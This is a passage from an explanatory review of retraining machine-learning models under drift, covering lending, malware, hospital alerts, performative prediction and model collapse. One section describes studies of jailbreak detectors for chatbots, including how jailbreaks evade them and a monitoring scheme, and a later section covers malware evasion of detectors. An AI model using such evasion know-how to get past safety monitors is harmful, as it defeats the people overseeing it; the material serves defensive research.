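The harm depends on how the lender made its decisions. If it decided using only the inputs in its records, the approved loans still show the right relation between those inputs and repayment. But they include nobody from the rejected groups, so the refitted model must extrapolate to them. The lender will also have no outcomes showing whether those groups later become safer or riskier.

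If staff also used information that isn't in the records, even the approved loans are misleading as training data. Suppose 100 applicants have the same recorded income and credit history. Fifty have steady jobs, and 5% of them would default. The other fifty don't have steady jobs, and 25% of them would default. A loan officer asks about employment and approves only the applicants with steady jobs. The next model learns a default rate of 5% for this profile, although the true rate is 15%. If the lender then drops the interview and approves all 100, it can expect 15 defaults instead of the 5 the model predicted.

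Random audits can correct this. The lender approves a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise reject, or the payments company investigates a few random unflagged payments, and each audited case gets a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. Reliable estimates need many audits when the outcome is rare. Suppose the company flags 1% of a million payments and audits one in a thousand of the rest. If 0.2% of the unflagged payments are fraudulent, the 990 audits find about two frauds, each representing a thousand. The estimate of missed fraud is around 2,000 payments, give or take 1,400. This is precise enough to detect a large new wave of fraud, but two frauds are far too few to train on. Audits also cost a lender money, because some of the randomly approved applicants default.

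### Choosing which cases to label

When labelling takes an expert's time, a team can use active learning, which means choosing which new cases to send to the expert. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, tested this on 1.5 million Windows programs. They trained a random forest on the first month of data. Each month after that, they tested it on the new programs, labelled a fixed share of them, added these to the training data and refitted. At a false positive rate of 1%, the average F1 was 66.3 without retraining and 91.4 when every new program was labelled.

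| Share labelled each month | Random choice | Most uncertain programs | Uncertain and varied programs (BADGE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.7 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| 2% | 81.4 | 71.4 | 81.9 |
| 5% | 83.1 | 85.3 | 86.5 |
| 10% | 86.5 | 90.4 | 90.3 |

With 10% of the labels, the better selection methods recovered about 96% of the loss. Labelling a random 10% recovered about 80%, so on this data most of the benefit came from having any current labels. With budgets of 1% or 2%, choosing the programs that the detector was least sure about worked worse than choosing at random, because a small set of borderline cases can be unrepresentative or full of outliers. BADGE avoids this by choosing programs that would change the model strongly and differ from each other.

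The 25-point loss probably overstates ordinary drift. The collection joins two yearly releases that sampled programs differently, so part of the change comes from how the data was gathered. The loss was smaller on Android apps, where the random forest scored 86.1 with full labelling and 78.1 without retraining. The choice of which apps to label also mattered more there. Labelling a random 10% raised the score to 81.4, and choosing the 10% with BADGE raised it to 84.4.

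Ten per cent of this Windows collection is still about 6,000 programs a month. Minnei and colleagues also assume that the experts' labels arrive before the next refit. A small labelling budget can help to meet that assumption, because a team that labels 300 programs a day needs about 20 days for 6,000 programs but about seven months for the whole monthly batch.

### Learning from inputs that have no labels yet

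Under pure label shift, recent inputs can replace labels. Suppose a fraud classifier flags 80% of frauds and 1% of legitimate payments. When fraud makes up 1% of payments, the classifier flags 1.79% of them, and when fraud rises to 3%, it flags 3.37%. The company can estimate the new share of fraud from the number of flags on the day it changes, and recalibrate. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model can adapt continually in this setting without new labels and perform competitively with someone who knew how the shares would change. The guarantee requires frauds to look the same as before. If a new scam slips past the classifier, the number of flags barely moves and the estimate stays too low.

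Other kinds of drift are much harder to correct without labels. Botos and colleagues tried 12 methods that use the newest unlabelled images, and none consistently beat plain training on the late labels with the same computing budget. Some train on the model's own predictions, which takes about twice the computation per step, and using that computation to train on older labelled images worked better. Others adjust the model just before it predicts to make its answers more confident. On the 39 million photographs, these methods increased the loss from a 10-step delay by 87%.

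Their own method uses new unlabelled images only to select training data from an archive of old labelled ones. It predicts a label for each new image, then retrains on archived images that have that label and look similar. On photographs of landmarks this recovered 87% to 100% of the accuracy lost to delay. On the 39 million photographs it recovered 16% to 33%, and on the yearbook portraits almost nothing. The archive can supply more examples of a landmark that has become popular again, but it contains no labelled portraits in a style that has just appeared. Part of the gain on landmarks came from training less heavily on the newest labelled batch, since replacing that batch with random old images also helped.

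### Training on the model's own answers

In self-training, the deployed model labels new cases and is then refitted as if those labels were true. The best evidence for self-training comes from detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into answering requests it was trained to refuse. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. They trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks, using human labels from the first month. Left unchanged, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

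They then retrained the detector every week on all the training data so far, using the current version to label all the prompts that arrived that week. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the self-trained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% for the unchanged one. Retraining with human labels for every prompt did no better.

Self-labelling can work because each version of the detector only has to label the following week's data correctly. A slightly altered jailbreak still resembles those the detector was trained on, so the detector labels it correctly. Training on it then prepares the next version for jailbreaks that have changed a little more. Piet and colleagues state that self-labelling works only if drift is slow and gradual, the first detector has enough training data, and retraining happens often enough to keep up.

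They tested these conditions by weakening the setup. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Setup | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial data, weekly refits | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Same, but refitting only on the most uncertain half | 98.0% | 97.8% | not given |
| One week of initial data, weekly refits | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
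| One week of initial data, monthly refits | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial data, refits every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Smaller model (TinyLlama), one month, weekly refits | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |

With only a week of initial data, self-training did no better than never retraining, and it fell further behind human labels as retraining became less frequent. In the table, human labels kept working in conditions where the detector's own labels stopped helping. The results don't establish that self-training made the detector worse, because the figures for never retraining are uncertain by about two points and Piet and colleagues ran most of these variations only once.

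The drift in this data may also be smoother than in real traffic. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on one website. Piet and colleagues sampled each template according to its votes or how fast it was gaining them. They interpolated the vote counts linearly between archived copies of the site, so part of the gradual change comes from the interpolation. The study also assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or do not adapt their prompts to evade it.

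### How the first mistakes become training labels

Self-training fails when a new kind of case appears that the model mostly gets wrong. Suppose 500 jailbreaks of a new type arrive in one week and the detector catches 50. Retraining on the detector's own labels treats 450 of them as harmless and 50 as harmful, so the detector learns that prompts of this type are usually safe. Next week it will probably catch fewer than one in ten. If it had caught 450 of the 500, it would have learned the opposite and would probably catch nearly all of them. Self-training tends to reinforce the label the model already gives to most cases of a type. If the retraining data had included no labels for the new type, the detector would have kept its original chance of catching it.

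Piet and colleagues tested their detector on jailbreaks from two automated generators absent from its training data. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% from one generator and 14% from the other. They therefore added a separate monitor that requires no training. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the monitor swaps the request in the prompt for ten other harmful requests and checks whether the chatbot answers those too. It caught 51% and 79% of the same prompts. Because the monitor tests what a prompt does, not how closely it resembles old examples, an analyst could use its findings to correct the training labels. On the ordinary data, the monitor caught 95.9% of the effective jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, so it was a poor replacement for the detector.

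In the malware tests of Minnei and colleagues, training a model on its own labels made it worse because it started with too many errors. Their unchanged Windows detector caught 57% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Training it further on its own most confident labels lowered F1 from 66.3 to about 60 when these covered 10% of the new programs, and to about 56 when they covered 80%. The unchanged jailbreak detector still caught 94.5% in the final month at a stricter false positive rate, so most of its own labels were right. For malware, adding the model's confident guesses to human labels did help when experts labelled 2% or less of the new programs, but it helped little when they labelled more.

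### Adapting without any new labels

*LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) aims to improve the guessed labels before training on them. Its labelling model trains on old labelled programs and new unlabelled ones together. One part of the network is trained to distinguish old programs from new ones, while the rest is trained to produce features that make them hard to tell apart, so that a rule learned on the old programs also applies to the new ones. The network is also trained to reconstruct each program from its features, which discourages it from discarding useful information.

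The method then keeps a guessed label only if the model is at least 95% confident and the program is not an outlier among others with the same label. On Windows malware from July to November 2024, this filter kept 61% of the new programs, and label accuracy rose from 79.8% before filtering to 88.2% after. A separate classifier trains on the kept programs and the original labelled ones. Each month the process starts again from the original human labels, so one month's mistakes do not carry over into the next.

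The final classifier averaged 82% accuracy on the following month's data. This was 7.6 to 12.6 points better than models that never adapted and 2.8 to 4 points worse than models updated with true labels. The result is useful where no analyst is available, but an 18% error rate is too high for a detector that must work unsupervised. The test also probably understates drift, because the harmless programs had no dates and Li and Bertino assumed these programs changed little. Canale found that unfamiliar harmless software can cause large jumps in false alarms.

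The method did poorly on rare types. When Li and Bertino used it to sort programs into seven malware families and a harmless class, it reached 52.9%, less than an earlier method with ten labelled examples per class. Its predictions improved markedly for classes with at least 244 unlabelled examples. The method also assumes that the new data contains no classes missing from the old data. This assumption holds for deciding whether a program is malicious, but not for naming its family, and new families usually start out rare.

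### Features that stay useful for longer

Even if the delay L is fixed, a company can reduce ΔL by reducing Δ. Because Δ depends on the worst-affected candidate model, ruling out candidates that rely on unstable features lowers it, though the remaining candidates may be less accurate at launch.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, tested this on Android apps, training on 2014 and testing on 2015 to 2025. They divide the training year into months and penalise the detector whenever scaling its scores up or down would make it fit a particular month better. A feature that signals malware strongly in March but weakly in October incurs this penalty, so training favours features that work equally well all year. For example, intrusive advertising software has to detect when the user is active and whether the phone has a network connection, but the exact commands it uses to do this change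 with each version of Android.

In the first test year the detector's average F1 was 0.928, compared with 0.859 for the same network with ordinary training. Its monthly scores came close to those of a detector refitted every month with new labels. By 2021 the advantage had shrunk, with scores of 0.717 and 0.689. The gain was also smaller for malware families absent from 2014 than for known ones, about 3% against 6%, so stable features only postpone the need for new labels.

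An older method that restrains unstable features in a simple linear detector shows the trade-off more clearly. It lowered first-year F1 from 0.858 to 0.824 but raised 2021 F1 from 0.645 to 0.716. It would hurt a company that refits every year and help one whose labels take several years to arrive.

Zheng and colleagues also combined their training method with regular updates. They refitted whenever F1 on the next month's apps fell below 0.90, each time adding labels for the 100 apps the detector was least sure about. Between 2015 and 2021 this took 38 updates, compared with 65 for an existing method under the same rule, so it needed 2,700 fewer labels. But the rule requires the true label of every app in the next month, which a real operator would not have. The reduction in practice would depend on how well the operator could tell from some other signal that the detector had started to fail.

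## When the model changes the data it is retrained on

A lender never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. When it approves an applicant, its prediction can also change the outcome. An applicant rated as risky pays a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. The team running the model sees that the data after launch differ from the training data, which looks like ordinary drift, and usually responds by retraining. But the retrained model leads to different decisions, which change the data again.

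### Stable points and optimal points

Suppose a website predicts how many minutes visitors will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. If the actual average is 10 minutes plus half the prediction, visitors watch for 10 minutes when the initial prediction is 0. A refit on that data predicts 10, and visitors then watch for 15 minutes. Further refits predict 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching 20, where the prediction equals the actual average. If visitors instead watched for 10 minutes plus 1.2 times the prediction, the refits would predict 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing without limit.

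A stable point, such as 20 here, is a model that has the lowest error of all candidates on the data that its own use produces. Refitting it returns the same model. An optimal point is the model with the lowest error when each candidate faces the data that its own use would produce. In symbols, with D(θ) for the data that arise when the model with parameters θ is in use and ℓ for the loss,

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

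Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, an upper bound on how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. The distance between two datasets is the average distance each data point would have to move to turn one into the other. The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The more steeply the loss curves, the less a small change in the data moves the best parameters. The smoothness β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change with the data or the parameters. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the video example, if the loss is half the squared error, γ and β both equal 1, so a feedback of 0.5 meets the condition and a feedback of 1.2 does not.

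Retraining converges slowly when εβ/γ is close to 1. Cutting the distance to the stable point at least tenfold takes 4 refits if the ratio is 0.5 and 45 if it is 0.95. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), the same ratio determines whether a model can give valid uncertainty ranges once repeated retraining has converged.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle, and Perdomo and colleagues give an example for each. The theorem does not cover most neural networks because their loss is not convex. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank whose applicants adjusted details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. Retraining settled after a few rounds when applicants could change little and diverged when they could change a lot.

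The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which rules out drift from any other cause. If the video's appeal without promotion rose from 10 minutes to 12, the stable point would move from 20 to 24. Feedback would double the effect of this outside change, and it would take several refits for the model to catch up.

### When the stable point is worse than the optimum

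In the video example, the prediction changes only the average watching time, and the stable point is also the optimal point. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, prove this for models that predict a number under squared error, and show that it no longer holds when the prediction also changes the spread of the outcomes. Prominent display might increase the spread by bringing in casual visitors, some of whom leave at once while others stay for an hour. Suppose the standard deviation of watching time is 1 minute plus a quarter of the prediction. Retraining still settles at 20, where the prediction is right on average, the standard deviation is 6 minutes and the mean squared error is 36. A prediction of 15.2 is too low by 2.4 minutes on average, but it reduces the standard deviation to 4.8 minutes and the mean squared error to 28.8.

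The stable point is therefore 25% worse. Kabra and Patel's formula for the relative gap is σ²/(1 − μ)², where μ is the effect of the prediction on the average (0.5 here) and σ is its effect on the spread (0.25). They call this a catastrophic failure of retraining, but if σ were 0.05, the gap would be 1%. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that stable and optimal points are close together when the data are not very sensitive to the model. Not every website would prefer the optimal point, because it lowers the error by showing the video less, which makes the audience easier to predict.

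Kabra and Patel can steer retraining to the optimal point by adding a penalty on large predictions. In this example the penalty weight has to be 0.158, and to calculate it the website would have to estimate how the prediction affects both the average and the spread.

A limited sample for each refit causes a further problem. Chance errors in one refit change the next batch of data, so they carry over. If every refit uses N examples and watching times have a fixed standard deviation σ₀, the squared distance from the stable point settles on average at

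$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{N(1-\mu^2)}$$

With a standard deviation of 5 minutes and 100 visitors per refit, a model without feedback would typically be off by 0.5 minutes. With μ = 0.5 the error is 0.58 minutes, and with μ = 0.9 it is 1.15. Retraining more times never brings the error to zero. With 10,000 visitors per refit it would be ten times smaller, so it matters mainly where data are scarce. Kabra and Patel remove the error by increasing, at each refit, either the amount of data or the penalty on changes from the previous model. With their suggested penalty, the model becomes the plain average of all the batches so far. That works when nothing else changes, but under temporal drift it has the same weakness as training on the full history.

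### Keeping strong feedback under control

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, the paper from which the video example is adapted, considers feedback too strong for the 2020 theorem. Hardt splits the outcome into a part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of the video, and a part proportional to the prediction. A penalty δ on large predictions divides each refit's result by 1 + δ, and retraining converges if the feedback is below 1 + δ. With a feedback of 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the video's prediction settles at 33.3 minutes instead of growing forever. This is a poor forecast, since visitors would watch for 50 minutes, but it can still be useful for ranking videos.

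For example, suppose visitors would watch video A for 10 minutes without promotion and video B for 5, but the site starts by predicting 0 minutes for A and 30 for B. Without the penalty, both predictions grow without limit and B always stays ahead. With the penalty, A overtakes B at the fifth refit, and the predictions settle at 33.3 for A and 16.7 for B. The ranking may still be wrong if promotion helps some videos more than others. With the same penalty, a video with quality 10 and feedback 0.5 settles at 10, below a video with quality 8 and feedback 0.8, which settles at 11.4.

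The website can also estimate the feedback from three successive models. If their predictions are 0, 10 and 15, the second rise is half the first, so the feedback is 0.5 and the site can move straight to 20, the value that repeated refits would approach. If tastes are also changing between refits, this calculation no longer separates feedback from drift. These results assume unlimited data at each refit. Hardt also covers a linear model that takes one small learning step after each new example. This model still converges if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, but steps of a fixed size can leave a random error that persists.

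### Alerts that prevent the outcome they predict

Suppose a hospital's model raises an alert for any patient with a predicted risk of 20% or more, and it flags a group of patients of whom 40% would deteriorate without extra care. The care that follows an alert prevents three-quarters of the deteriorations, so only 10% of the flagged patients deteriorate. The hospital then refits the model on these records. The new model predicts a risk of 10% for such patients and raises no alert, so 40% deteriorate. After the next refit, the model predicts 40%, the alerts return, and the cycle repeats. With 100 such patients in each period, the number who deteriorate alternates between 10 and 40. The average is 25, compared with 10 if the hospital had never retrained.

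The refit test described earlier would recommend the harmful replacement. Where 10% of recent patients deteriorate, the new model predicts 10% and the old one predicts 40%. The old model looks inaccurate because its alerts lead to treatment that prevents deterioration. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, point out that models prompting the most effective treatments may therefore have the lowest measured accuracy.

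This example has no stable point, because the outcome jumps at the threshold. Lowering the prediction from 20% to 19.9% raises the share who deteriorate from 10% to 40%, so the data have no finite sensitivity ε. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice, because people often act when a prediction crosses a cutoff.

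In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the problem by letting an institution choose at random among several models. A stable mixture always exists, meaning that no single model would have a lower error on the data the mixture produces. Their algorithm finds one for any convex loss, however the predictions affect the data. The number of models it has to deploy is roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision, which is far fewer than earlier methods needed at high precision. A model with 1,000 parameters could still need thousands of deployments, though, and Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform may manage only a few dozen a year.

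For the hospital, a stable mixture would predict just over 20% for two-thirds of the marked patients and just under 20% for the rest. The predictions would be accurate, because 20% of the patients would deteriorate on average. But a third of the patients would get no alert, and if all of them got one, only 10% would deteriorate. Refitting on the full history leads to nearly the same result. The average deterioration rate over all past periods falls below 20% after a few periods of alerts and rises above it after one period without them, so the hospital ends up with alerts in two periods out of three.

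*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always achievable, however strongly they influence events, but are often undesirable. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. A patient has a 50% risk of a heart attack or stroke without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat in proportion to the predicted risk. A stable model could predict 30%, leading to mild treatment that leaves the patient's risk at exactly 30%.

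### Simulated and real hospitals

The best-known measurements come from *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023), which used 130,000 intensive care admissions at two hospital systems in New York and Boston to simulate doctors acting on a model's predictions. The simulations varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. At a threshold that caught 90% of deaths, a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it leaves unflagged) after a single retraining. A model that left 70 of every 100 survivors unflagged before retraining would leave between 43 and 64 unflagged afterward.

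Other models in the same hospital can cause the same problem. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when its training data came from patients whose doctors were already using a model for acute kidney injury. Doctors who prevent a kidney injury sometimes also prevent a death, so the early signs are less strongly associated with death in the records. When doctors used both models at once, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

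The ranges are probably wide because the assumptions about the doctors and the treatment differ, and a hospital rarely knows in advance which assumptions will hold. Vaid and colleagues concluded that no single way of updating a model works in every case. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), ACP Internist's summary of the study, advises simulating each updating strategy at each site before using it.

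In real hospitals, a model's effect on its own data is hard to separate from ordinary drift. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from January 2018 to March 2022. In the last year, actual readmissions may have begun to fall relative to predicted ones. They note that care may have improved or the model may have lost calibration. Recalibrating would be right if the model had lost calibration, but it would hide an improvement in care.

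### Self-fulfilling predictions

Predictions can also bring about the outcomes they describe. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, doctors do not offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital refits the model on these records, it predicts 0%. Unlike the alert model, this one stabilizes, and its predictions are accurate. More retraining cannot correct it, because the new data contain no transplant patients who received ECMO. If the machines improve, the records will not show that these patients could now survive.

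AUROC can rise while such a model does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients and reserves it for those who a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

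For example, suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common and 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months, with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Before the new policy, all patients receive radiotherapy, half of them survive, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. Under the new policy, 40% survive and the AUROC is 0.71. A team that monitors only AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

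Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a hospital used to give everyone a treatment that helps every group, and begins to reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, the patients who lose the treatment are harmed while the model's AUROC stays the same or rises. If the hospital used to treat nobody and starts to treat high-risk patients, a fall in AUROC means that the model is helping. They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed any outcomes, so it is useless for deciding on treatment. The proofs cover only a model with a single yes/no input and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They are a reason to measure patients' outcomes directly, but these interpretations of AUROC may not hold in other hospitals.

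### Estimating the risk without treatment

The hospital with the alerts needs to know how many patients would deteriorate without them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group of patients who receive no risk score and get the usual care. The hospital refits the model on this group alone and uses the refitted model to score everyone else. Patients who were scored but not treated cannot replace the holdout set, because their doctors had seen the score.

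Suppose the hospital has 1,000 marked patients a year and holds out 50. About 20 of the 50 will deteriorate instead of 5, which is 15 extra cases. The estimated risk will be 40%, give or take 7 points, safely above the threshold. Refitting once a year on everyone would lead to 150 extra cases a year on average. Keeping the original model would lead to none in this example, so a holdout set is worthwhile only if the underlying risk is also drifting and the hospital has to retrain. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions that include drift, that the total harm under their method grows with the number of patients N as N^(2/3). If the population is eight times larger, the harm per patient halves. The harm per patient does not fall under any method that leaves a lasting error in the risk score.

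Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that leaving patients without a useful score is ethically uncomfortable, but argue that the holdout limits the harm to a small group, while the alternatives give everyone inaccurate scores. They apply the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so simply refitting the score would underestimate the danger for the women who most need aspirin.

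A less drastic step is to record which patients had an alert and what care they received. Vaid and colleagues recommend this, and Mount Sinai's announcement of their study, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, includes a call for hospitals to start promptly. If the hospital knows that its care prevents three-quarters of deteriorations, it can divide the observed 10% by one quarter to recover the true risk of 40%. This correction depends on an accurate estimate of the effect of care. If the hospital believed that its care prevented less than half of deteriorations, it would estimate the risk at below 20% and stop the alerts.

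A hospital can estimate that effect by comparing patients just above and just below the threshold. Patients with predicted risks of 19% and 21% are almost equally ill, but only those at 21% get an alert, so a difference in their outcomes measures the alert's effect. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this comparison to models that change during the study. In its simulations, 3,000 patients were enough for stable results. The estimate applies to patients near the threshold and may not hold for much sicker ones.

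Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomised trials in which some hospitals or wards use the model and others do not, but these can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end. They also recommend models that predict each patient's outcome both with and without treatment. In the ECMO example, such a model could predict that a transplant patient has a poor outlook but would still benefit from ECMO. Building one requires data on similar patients who did and did not get the treatment, so a hospital that has stopped treating a whole group cannot do it from its own recent records.

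### Generative models trained on their own output

A language model changes its future training data when people publish text it wrote and developers train the next model on it. A 2023 editorial published with the study by Vaid and colleagues warned that language models collapse when developers train them repeatedly on their own output. Hardt's review of later work gives a more favourable picture. Some studies from 2024, including one by Shumailov and colleagues, found that repeated training on generated text can make a model lose parts of the original distribution, which is known as model collapse. Others, including one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, found that keeping real data in the training set can prevent this.

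Model collapse starts when a sample leaves out rare phrases. If a phrase has a probability of one in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 phrases will miss it about 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample without the phrase would not produce it, and neither would any later model if each is trained only on the previous one's output.

A simple calculation shows why it helps to keep old data. Suppose a model is a single number, the average of its training data, and each generation produces as much new data as the original real batch contained. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's error.

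| Training data for each new model | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest generated batch only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Real batch and all generated batches so far | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Real batch and latest generated batch | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

If each batch of generated data replaces the last, every generation adds its own chance error to the errors it inherits. The total error levels off if the batches accumulate instead, because each new one is a smaller share of the whole. Generated data doesn't make the model better than the original in either case, because it contains no new information about the world.

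Hardt analyses a different problem, in which the first model is wrong and real data has to correct it. If a fixed share of each training set is new real data and the rest comes from the latest model, the remaining error shrinks by that share every round. With 10% real data, the error falls to about a tenth of its original size in 22 rounds. The share can decline over time, but if it declines too fast, some of the error never goes away. For example, if the share starts at 50% and halves every round, about 29% of the original error remains.

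Accumulating data reduces the error much more slowly here, because the mistakes of early models stay in the pool. If 10% of the data added each round is real, about half of the original error remains after 1,000 rounds. In both calculations, keeping the real data and discarding old generated text works better than keeping everything, but a developer can do this only if they can tell real text from generated text.

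Hardt's equations for language models assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, so they do not include the sampling losses that start a collapse. Under these assumptions, a model trained only on its own output stays the same. Together, the results suggest that collapse is a danger for a developer that replaces its real data with generated text, but not an inevitable result of generated text on the web.

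A fixed archive of real text prevents collapse but does not keep a model up to date. Li and colleagues' web-trained language models did worse on text from after their last update, and more text from the same archive would not have contained information about later events. A developer therefore needs a continuing supply of new human writing as well as the archive.

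## When an opponent responds to each update

Thieves, malware writers and people who write jailbreaks try to make a model fail, unlike the hospital patients and website visitors who also change its data. When the payments company installs a new fraud classifier, thieves notice which of their payments it blocks and switch to the kinds that still go through. This is adversarial drift, a change in the data that opponents choose in response to the current model. Last month's data is a slightly outdated guide to next month under ordinary drift, but under adversarial drift it shows attacks aimed at the previous version, and next month's attacks will be whatever works against the new one.

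The refit test is therefore too optimistic when there is an opponent. Suppose the deployed classifier catches 70% of current fraud and a refit catches 95% of the fraud in a held-out sample from the same weeks. Installing the refit raises the catch rate by 25 percentage points that day. Thieves then abandon the kinds of payment it catches and make more of the kinds found in the 5% it misses. How long the gain lasts depends on how quickly they learn what works and copy each other.

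Tests on historical data have the same weakness. *Trident* (2026) describes how attackers change their malware after defenders update their systems. But malware writers in 2019 and 2020 were responding to the commercial detectors of the time, not to the research model that Canale later refitted on their programs. That model's 99.5% detection rate after monthly refits probably overstates what a widely used detector would achieve on the same schedule.

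Opponents can also exploit a short training window. Thieves who know two tricks can alternate between them, so that the classifier is always trained on the trick they have just dropped.

Researchers have long argued against leaving a detector fixed. *A Research Agenda* (2019) called any fixed model a "sitting duck" once an attacker has found one weak point, and urged work on models that change continually while in use. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a study of attacks on computer networks, adds that a defender who waits to measure drift always lags behind an opponent who chooses when to change. Neither argument establishes what the updates should contain.

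### Fresh data does little against deliberate evasion

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trained seven kinds of detector on Android apps from 2021 or 2022 and tested them on apps from later years, up to 2024. The detectors' average F1 was 80.4 out of 100 in the first month after training. Over the whole test period, detectors that were never updated averaged 26.7, while those that received labels each month for the 400 new apps they were least sure about averaged 49.8. The monthly labels closed about two-fifths of the gap to the first month's score.

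They also measured deliberate evasion by having an automated attacker alter malware that the detectors had caught, without changing what the malware does. The evasion rate is the share of this malware that the detectors then classified as harmless. The attacker had access only to the detector's verdicts in one version of the test and full access to the detector in the other. Some detectors were trained adversarially, which means that such altered programs were added to their training data with the correct label.

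| Detector | Average F1 | Evasion, verdicts only | Evasion, full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 93.9% | 99.9% |
| Monthly labels | 49.8 | 88.5% | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training at the start, never updated | 29.5 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training at the start, then monthly labels | 47.9 | 20.6% | 19.4% |
| Monthly labels and new adversarial examples each month | 49.0 | 0.8% | 0.6% |

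Retraining on fresh data nearly doubled the average F1 but barely changed robustness, probably because a month's new apps include few programs altered to evade this particular detector, so it learns nothing about them. Adversarial training prevented nearly all evasion but barely slowed the loss from drift. When the hardened detectors were updated monthly with only ordinary new apps, evasion rose from under 1% to about 20%. Only the combination of fresh data and adversarial training did well on both measures.

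The 0.6% applies to an opponent who does not respond to the monthly updates, because McFadden and colleagues fixed the attacker's strategy at the start of the test period. In a separate experiment, they hardened detectors against half of the alterations available to the attacker. An attacker with full access who used only that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one who could also use the other half succeeded 91.3% of the time. Protection against evasion therefore goes out of date too, and a defender has to keep generating new adversarial examples as opponents find new methods. Adversarial training also lowered F1 in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8.

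*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) found the same gap between being up to date and being robust, though its size depended on the attack. The paper tested a Windows malware detector that adapts each month using 500 newly labelled programs. An attack with full access to the model, which changes the detector's numerical inputs directly, succeeded every time. This result is best read as a worst case, because the changed inputs may not correspond to any working program. A more realistic attack, which alters the program and sees only the detector's score, succeeded 13% of the time. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against an older detector of a different design.

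Hardening reduced the two attacks' success rates to as low as 3.2% and 5.1%, but protection against one attack did not carry over to the other. Detectors hardened against the realistic attack still failed every time against the direct one. The fastest way to harden against the realistic attack lengthened a monthly update from 0.24 to 0.76 hours and lowered malware detection by at most 4 points. The slowest took 18.4 hours and lowered detection by 32 to 44 points, while adding only about 2 points of robustness. The fastest method fits easily into a monthly schedule, but few operators would accept the slowest.

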